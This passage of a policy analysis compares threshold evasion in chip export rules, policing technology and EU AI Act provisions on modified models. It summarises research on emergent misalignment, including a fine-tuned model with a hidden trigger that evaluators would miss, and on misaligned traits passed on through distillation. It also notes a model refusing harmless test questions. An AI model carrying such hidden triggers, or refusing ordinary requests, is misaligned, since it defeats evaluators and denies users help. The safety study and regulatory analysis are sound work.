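BIS appears to have set the density limit, 5.92, just below the A100's density of 6.04. A data center chip now needed a full license for China if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. An A100 cut in half would score only 2,496, but with half the silicon its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would cover it. A manufacturer could lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but silicon is expensive, so this would cost more than reducing interconnect speed did.

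BIS also created a lower tier for chips somewhat below these limits. A company could export these chips to China only after notifying the agency and waiting for its answer. For data center chips, this tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Rhodium Group read the package as a signal to chip designers not to bother making high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually restrict those chips too. AMD had been considering its own versions for China, and Rhodium Group judged that the new rules had ended those plans.

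### The H20

About three weeks after BIS announced the new limits, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China. The most powerful was the H20. The table compares it with its predecessors, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Performance score | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Full license for China, 2022 rule | Full license for China, 2023 rule |
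|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 also fell outside the lower tier, with a score just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. Nvidia had cut the computing power that the rule measured and restored full interconnect speed, which was no longer a criterion.

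Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, even though its performance score was about 15% of the H100's. The likely explanation is that the H20 could read from its memory at 4,000 GB/s, 19% faster than the H100's roughly 3,350 GB/s. To produce each new word fragment, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Neither of the 2023 limits covered memory speed. They published the 20% figure before mass production began, so it was more of a forecast than a finding from chips in use.

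The H20 is a less clear case of threshold avoidance than the A800. BIS had said it was mainly worried about chips for training frontier models, and the H20 was much weaker for training than the chip it replaced because training depends more on arithmetic. On that reading the rule worked, because Nvidia gave up most of what the government wanted to restrict. But BIS also wanted to limit the military use of AI systems, which involves running models as well as training them. Developers now rely much more on computation while a model is running, for example to let it reason at length before answering, so the H20's strength in running models matters more than it seemed to in 2023.

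In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling a near-copy. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. A redesign that looks profitable can therefore become very expensive if the rule changes before the chips are sold. In July the government changed course and said it would grant licenses.

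### The rules in 2026

In January 2026 the government made it easier to sell stronger chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These chips include the H200, which combines the H100's processor with faster memory. The new performance limit was more than four times the 4,800 set in 2022. Nvidia had less reason to design a weaker chip once it could apply to sell a much stronger one.

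The conditions also make a special version for China less attractive. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory must check samples from each shipment. For each product, the computing power a company exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so a company can't export a chip that it sells only in China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a proclamation issued the day before the rule took effect imposed a 25% duty on US imports of some chips with similar specifications.

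Chinese companies could also get around the limits without redesigned chips, by using restricted chips in data centers outside China. The 2023 rules partly closed this route by requiring a license when the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned, as CSET had pointed out in its analysis of the 2023 rules.

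BIS addressed rentals three years later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million points of total performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies based in embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing the chips between buildings. Companies will still plan around the threshold, even though the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count them together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

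The same rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considered these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to others. Since January 2025, regulators have presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted ones for data centers. If a chip's designer is not on an approved list, the factory has to show that the chip falls outside the controls, and the new rule gives it fewer ways to do so. The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the industry, which a numerical limit alone does not do.

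Each redesign gave Chinese buyers something useful, but less than they would have had without the rules. For about a year they had the A800 and H800, which were close to the originals. The H20 was clearly worse for training. A threshold can still work when a company designs a product to fit under it, because the product may be worse in the way the regulator intended. The harder problem for BIS was speed. It took a year to respond to the A800 and about three years to deal with rented chips, while a new generation of AI models can appear much sooner.

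Nvidia's motive was also unusually strong, because it stood to lose sales in China, one of its largest markets. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter now assumes none from data center computing in China. The chip rules limited who could buy a product, and no one was trying to exempt an AI model from a safety test. The history is therefore good evidence of how quickly a skilled company can redesign a product to save a large market, but little evidence of what a company would do to save the cost of an evaluation.

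### Tracking people without their faces

A rule can also apply to a specific method. Several American cities and states restrict police use of face recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a known person. San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans, and Maine and Montana sharply limit its use. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) counts at least a dozen states with some limits.

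Veritone sells software called Track that finds people in video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Police can use it to follow one person across footage from different cameras and build a timeline of where they went. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reports that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it in 2024. Because the software doesn't analyze faces, and clothing is not usually considered biometric data, many face-recognition laws may not cover it.

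Comments by Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, are unusually direct evidence of intent. He told the magazine that the idea behind Track was to help identify possible criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He also gave a reason unrelated to the law, that faces are often hidden or blurred in video. Another Veritone executive said Track was meant for finding the important parts of long recordings, not for general surveillance.

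It's less certain that police have used Track to get around a ban. The magazine's headline says they are, but the article says it is unclear whether anyone has adopted the software in places that ban face recognition. The case shows that a company built and sold a substitute with these laws in mind, but not yet that the substitute made any of them ineffective.

There is better evidence of police avoiding the laws without any new software. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that officers in San Francisco and Austin asked other agencies to run face-recognition searches for them. This is more like renting a restricted chip abroad than designing the A800, because the technology stays the same and someone else operates it.

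How much Track undermines the laws depends on their purpose. Many were passed after wrongful arrests in which officers trusted a mistaken match between a face and a name. A description of someone's coat doesn't supply a name, so Track may be less likely to cause that error. If the laws were meant to stop the police from following people around a city, Track differs much less from face recognition. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that if someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, the software can match them from one day to the next. He considered such tracking "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Unlike face recognition, Track also works on footage in which no face is visible, including video that the police previously had no practical way to search.

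## When a changed model counts as new, and when it may skip tests

AI models are harder to tell apart than chips such as Nvidia's H800 and H20. After releasing a model, a developer can train it further, or leave the weights alone and give it new tools, new instructions or more time to reason, and it may sell every version under one name. A rule that applies to each model therefore needs a test for when a changed model counts as new. If every change counted, a developer that updates its product weekly would have to repeat every evaluation weekly, but if no change counted, a developer could test one version and sell another without testing it.

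Chemical regulators have an easier version of this problem, because a molecule of PFOA is the same whoever makes it. But few products are completely pure, so REACH guidance normally treats a product as a single substance if one constituent makes up at least 80% of it.

The EU's AI rules use a criterion based on compute to help decide who is responsible for a changed model. They use a comparison with an older model to decide how much testing the responsible company can skip.

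### Who is responsible for a changed model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission reads the AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds its general abilities. Anything the original provider does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes the provider's later work as "never a new model".

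A changed model that legally counts as the same model is not exempt from further tests, because its provider must keep assessing its risks throughout its lifecycle. Most large developers do this under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its chapter on safety and security. If a deliberate change materially undermines the developer's earlier case that the model is safe enough, the developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. More training, new tools and extra computation while the model runs can all have this effect, though the developer makes the first judgment about whether they have.

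The Commission applies a different rule to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose the original has 100 billion parameters and took 10^25 FLOP to train, the amount above which EU law presumes systemic risk. The usual estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the size of its training data:

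10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

A third of the compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an outside company would have to train the model on roughly another 5.6 trillion tokens before it counted as the provider. Very few companies do anything like this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

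The Commission made the test relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have caught small changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones. However, a relative test allows the largest models to be modified with a lot of compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without reaching the threshold, while a model trained from scratch with the same amount would be presumed to have systemic risk.

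A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original's compute uses a fallback limit, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. For the 10^26 FLOP model, this limit is ten times stricter than the one for a company that knows the compute. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a modifier that reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 3.9 × 10^24.

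A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This seems to assume that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

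### Comparison with a reference model

Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify on the risk of cyberattacks but not on the risk of biological weapons.

The earlier model must first qualify as a safe reference model. Normally the developer must have completed a full risk assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must also know the model well. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know their own models, but for another company's model they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

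A reference model normally needs a full assessment, but any model on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without one. Chemicals on the first TSCA inventory got similar treatment. The exception matters less each year, since a new model that performs no better than one from mid-2025 is well behind the frontier.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

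- The developer has looked for ways the new model could cause the harm in question and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

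It must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

| Duty | What happens if the new model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
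| Published summary of the model report | Not required |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all the company's models qualify |
| Search for risks, light-weight benchmarks and a written justification to the AI Office | Still required |

The exemption makes most sense for models that a company releases together. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them. Campos sees this as one of the ways the Code concentrates effort on the frontier.

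METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows how a company might apply the exemption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a hypothetical developer that runs lighter evaluations to confirm that the new model stays within the established limits. The developer still watches for unexpected behavior and fully assesses any risk the exemption doesn't cover.

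If each model served as the reference for the next, risk could creep upward as small gains in capability added up to a large one. The Code seems to prevent this, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment hasn't completed it and so can't serve as a reference.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if evidence emerges that it is dangerous. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. The appendix doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model during that time, but the Code's general duty to act on unacceptable risks still applies.

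### Read-across from one chemical to another

Chemical companies have a similar way to avoid tests, called read-across. A company predicts an untested chemical's hazards from data on a similar, tested one, so it often doesn't need to run a new animal study.

REACH requires the company to explain why the similarity between the two molecules should extend to the particular hazard. The company might show that the chemicals share a reactive group, that the body breaks both down into the same product, or that a hazard rises or falls in a regular pattern across a series of related chemicals. It normally supports this explanation by running the same short tests on both chemicals. The original study must also have measured the right effects over a long enough exposure. The European Chemicals Agency judges the argument hazard by hazard, and it has often rejected read-across when the company showed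 little beyond similar structures.

In its assessment of GenX, EPA was justified in using studies of the GenX acid's ammonium salt to set a reference dose that also applies to the acid, because both release the same negatively charged ion in water.

Without a mechanism like this, similarity can mislead badly. In 1972 a fabric-coating plant in Columbus, Ohio, began replacing one solvent, methyl isobutyl ketone, with another, methyl n-butyl ketone. The two have the same atoms and differ only in a short carbon chain, which is branched in the old solvent and straight in the new one. The old solvent had caused no outbreak of nerve disease, but within about a year investigators found nerve damage in 86 of the plant's workers. The body readily turns the straight-chain solvent, but not the branched one, into a compound that damages nerves. Regulators' formal rules for read-across came later and are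 meant to prevent this error.

A regular pattern can also have exceptions. PFAS with shorter carbon chains usually leave the body faster, but Olsen and colleagues (2007) found an exception when they followed 26 retired workers from a fluorochemical plant. The level of PFHxS, which has six carbons, took 8.5 years on average to fall by half in the workers' blood, compared with 5.4 years for PFOS, which has eight.

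Appendix 2 shares several features with read-across. Developers compare the models one risk at a time and run quick tests on both. They also reason in the cautious direction, from one model to another that is no more capable, much as a chemical company may argue that its substance can't be worse than a more toxic relative. The main difference is that a developer doesn't have to explain why two models with similar scores should behave alike, though it must report that it knows of no important difference between them. That might be enough if models with similar training, scores or origins were reliably similar in safety. Researchers have tested this for each kind of similarity.

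### Small changes with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, such as the view that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

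In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The answers used to train the second model were nearly the same as those that had caused the problem, and only the apparent reason for giving them had changed. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. It became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

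By the Commission's measure, this was a minute change. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tuning used about 3 million. On the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, that would take

6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

which is nearly two million times less than the one-third line. Later researchers needed even smaller interventions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had the same effect on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to a model's weights, was enough.

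It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping the training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on that task. This is consistent with the findings on adapters, since researchers can produce an effect on purpose with well-chosen data even if ordinary fine-tuning rarely does. Most small modifications are therefore probably harmless in this respect. But the paper also found more severe effects in larger models, and the AI Act's heavier duties cover the largest ones.

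The percentages warrant some caution. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A single rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Betley's comparison with the control models is more reliable because the team scored all the models the same way.

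The reason narrow training has such wide effects is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A company making a read-across argument for a fine-tuned model would therefore lack the explanation that chemical regulators insist on. There are early signs that one may be possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models reading test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could partly predict from this activity how well aligned the models' answers would be after the fine-tuning.

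A fine-tuned model like Betley's could qualify to skip tests under Appendix 2. Teaching a model to write flawed code is unlikely to raise its scores on hacking or biology benchmarks, so the model would probably meet the condition on scores. The appendix counts a change in a model's tendencies as a relevant difference, but only if the developer knows about it. A developer that believed its training data was ordinary code would have no particular reason to check for such a change.

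### Traits that pass between related models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They call this distillation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues studied what a student picks up beyond the content of that output. In their simplest experiment, they instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The fresh copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

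More worrying traits passed the same way. The team had a misaligned teacher, trained on Betley's insecure code, write reasoning for math problems. They removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, then trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no such effect on a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started training from the same initial weights, were an exception.

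A short piece of mathematics helps explain why origin matters. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small amount of training has moved the teacher's weights by d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. When the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move by approximately

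η × JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, one multiplies this by d:

d · (η × JᵀJd) = η × |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher or, at worst, stays the same distance away. This holds whatever the training examples are about, which is why training on numbers can pass on the teacher's liking for owls. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. It also covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands, so the experiments remain the main evidence.

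The effect seems fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that it depended on a small number of tokens at which teacher models with different traits would have produced different outputs. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Developers who know to try may therefore be able to prevent it easily.

The Commission's method of counting compute captures only some of this inheritance. If a developer builds a new model from an old one's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's total. If the new model learns from the old one's outputs instead, the compute used to generate those outputs counts unless they are publicly available, but the compute used to train the old model doesn't. A new model could therefore inherit an undetected trait from a very large one while its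 own compute figure stayed low.

A model's lineage, meaning the base model and any later models it descends from, is therefore useful evidence of a shared hazard. If evaluators find a hidden problem in one model, they have good reason to check others with the same base, particularly any that learned from its outputs. Shared lineage is much weaker evidence of shared safety. Only one short round of training separated Betley's misaligned model from the GPT-4o that gave no misaligned answers.

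### Similar scores and different reliability

Appendix 2 relies heavily on benchmark scores, and a single score can leave out a lot. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill and logic but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

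They calculated how often a model answered correctly on a single try, which is what most benchmarks report. They also estimated how often it would be right every time if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. For one question, the chance of four correct answers in four tries comes from counting combinations. If a model was right in five of its six tries, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries contain no error:

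5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

Its accuracy on a single try is 83%, and it is certain to be right at least once in four tries. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
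| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries at a question must be right. Some widening is inevitable because small error rates compound over 16 tries. If errors were random and equally likely on every question, a model with 91.2% accuracy would get all 16 right only 23% of the time. Opus 5.5 does much better than that because its errors cluster on certain questions. A single-try score doesn't show whether a model fails a few questions every time or many questions occasionally.

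The study also bears on what counts as the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are successive versions by name, but the share of groups they answered perfectly differs by 24 percentage points. Results can also change when a model's weights don't. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason more before answering, the share of groups it answered perfectly rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. The Code lists extra computation at run time among the possible reasons for a new assessment.

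The shortcut that Campos describes depends on whether a larger model's results hold for the smaller models in the same range. Reliability generally rose with model size within each company's range, but Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored above its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above the larger Opus 5.5. These gaps are within the margins of error, and Opus scored lower largely because it refused some harmless questions. The gaps are a reason to test the smaller models, but they don't show that the shortcut usually fails.

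The results come from easy questions, chosen because models had failed them, and don't measure danger. How far they apply to safety depends on the risk. Someone who wants a model to write malicious software can keep trying until it succeeds once, so evaluators need to know the best result in many attempts. A safeguard that blocks such requests has to work every time. A single-try average measures neither the best result nor whether the safeguard always works, so two models could have the same average even if one were easier to misuse.

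Sixteen of the 18 models came out after late July 2026, within about four months of the paper. Under Appendix 2, a developer has six months to replace a discredited reference model. By then, the developer may have released several more models that relied on the same comparison.

### What compute, scores and lineage miss

The one-third test measures how much training a modifier has done, but Betley's experiment shows that what the model learned can matter far more. Although compute is still a reasonable way to decide who should take over the paperwork for a heavily rebuilt model, it is a poor way to decide whether a changed model is still safe. The Commission's assumption that the original provider can foresee the effects of small modifications also looks doubtful.

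Benchmark scores come closer to what regulators care about, but they cover only the abilities someone chose to test, under the test's conditions. They can miss a change in a model's tendencies, a trigger the evaluator doesn't know about, or rare failures. Evaluators can use a model's lineage to decide where to look for problems that no benchmark covers, but lineage reveals little about what the latest round of training changed.

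Even a developer that combined all three could miss the effects of a fine-tune like Betley's, because only testing the changed model's behavior would reveal them.

Not every update needs a full assessment, and requiring one would leave evaluators less time for models that are more likely to be dangerous. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends a check that takes much less work, testing a large model's alignment at several points during fine-tuning as well as at the end. Appendix 2 could require a behavioral check of this kind, with repeated tries, before a developer relies on similar capability scores. It could also require every related model to be checked promptly when a reference model loses its status, because lineage is most informative then.

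## Do per-model thresholds invite the same evasion?

DuPont replaced one named chemical with GenX, and Nvidia designed the A800 around one number in an export rule. The argument that AI developers will respond to safety rules in the same way has five premises:

1. The rule's duties attach to single models, or to a measured trait such as training compute.
2. A developer can cheaply make a variant that falls outside the rule.
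3. The variant keeps the dangerous capability.
4. The variant reaches users without equivalent testing.
5. The developer, or a rival, gains by making it.

A per-model rule invites deliberate evasion only if all five conditions are true. If only the last is false, capable models can still end up outside the rule without anyone intending it.

### What the duties attach to

The American laws fit the first premise well. Most of SB 53's requirements depend on both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that SB 53 and New York's law place duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

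One objection is that these laws also regulate companies. A large developer in California must have a safety framework for the whole company, and the European Commission can extend its rules to a model below 10^25 FLOP. But the California requirement applies only once a company has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, however dangerous its other models are. In the EU, the compute threshold is legally only a presumption, but it may matter more than that suggests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the Commission's AI Office has few staff and needs some way to choose which models to examine, and the threshold gives it one.

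Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to making the model the target of regulation at all. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen job applicants, and each use has its own risks. These uses share little beyond technical properties such as the model's size and compute, which are easy to measure but are poor proxies for most harms. They would rather regulators target uses and their effects. That would work for hiring or lending, where a regulator can find the company using the model. It would do less to prevent cyberattacks, because attackers will ignore rules on use, so there is still a case for placing some duties on the model's developer.

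### Getting under a compute threshold

Lawmakers chose compute because, for several years, it predicted capability fairly well. Models improved at a steady rate as developers added compute and data to pre-training, so regulators could roughly forecast a new model's capabilities. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. Caputo argued in January 2025 that the link between compute and capability was weakening because developers were running short of good training text and had begun to improve models in other ways.

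Better design is one of them. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 equalled or beat that Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

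Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can add a lot of ability for little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length before answering. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 scored 80% on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek later reported that this work took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. An outside company that did the same to someone else's model would be far below the Commission's one-third threshold.

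Distillation gives a small model some of the benefit of a large "teacher" model's training without repeating it. How much of the teacher's compute counts towards the small model's total depends on the accounting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, whereas the Commission's final guidelines leave out the compute used to train them. New York's legislature first passed a definition that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended law uses the 10^26 test alone.

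Finally, a developer or user can spend more compute while the model is running. The model can reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one worked, as with code meant to break into a system. None of this computation counts as training, so the same model can be much more capable in 2026 than when its developer calculated its training compute. In recent results from Kelly and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly doubled the share of question groups it answered perfectly by reasoning more.

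The laws deal with part of this. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). So a developer can't train a model to just under 10^26 FLOP, add a large amount of reinforcement learning and stay outside the law. But counting post-training makes little difference when it is as efficient as R1's. Even with post-training included, R1's total would have been about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

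Training frontier models still takes enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, but it expected this to be temporary because developers would scale up again once they had more chips. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP also suggests that frontier models will keep needing a lot of compute. The second premise therefore holds for models somewhat behind the frontier, but probably not for the best model at any given time.

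### How much capability survives

A cheap variant matters only if it still has the capabilities that worried the regulator. DeepSeek's distilled models give some idea of how much capability a smaller model keeps. The company made them by fine-tuning several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated with R1. The table shows the scores DeepSeek reported for these models on the mathematics exam and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

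| Model | Parameters | Mathematics exam | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | Not published | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept most of its teacher's ability with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics, but on the science questions it did only somewhat better than guessing, which would score 25%. Distillation seems to pass on a way of working through problems more easily than knowledge, since a small model has less room to store facts. If this carries over to dangerous capabilities, distillation would preserve less of the ability to help with a biological weapon, which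 takes a lot of specialised knowledge, than of the ability to search code for flaws. However, these exam scores don't measure danger.

A variant under the threshold may also be weaker in just the way the regulator wanted, as the H20 chip was for training. This is a good defense of compute thresholds only if the danger comes solely from the most capable model in the world. A weaker model can still be dangerous if an attacker's targets can't withstand the attacks it helps with, so how much last year's capabilities still matter depends on how quickly defenders improve.

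### GPT-4.1 and the frontier label

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the document in which it usually reports a model's safety tests. No law required a card at the time, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not release a separate one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o at programming. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. But OpenAI was right that rivals already had stronger coding models, and it released its own stronger model, o3, two days later. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with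 it and did not surpass o3. OpenAI also published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

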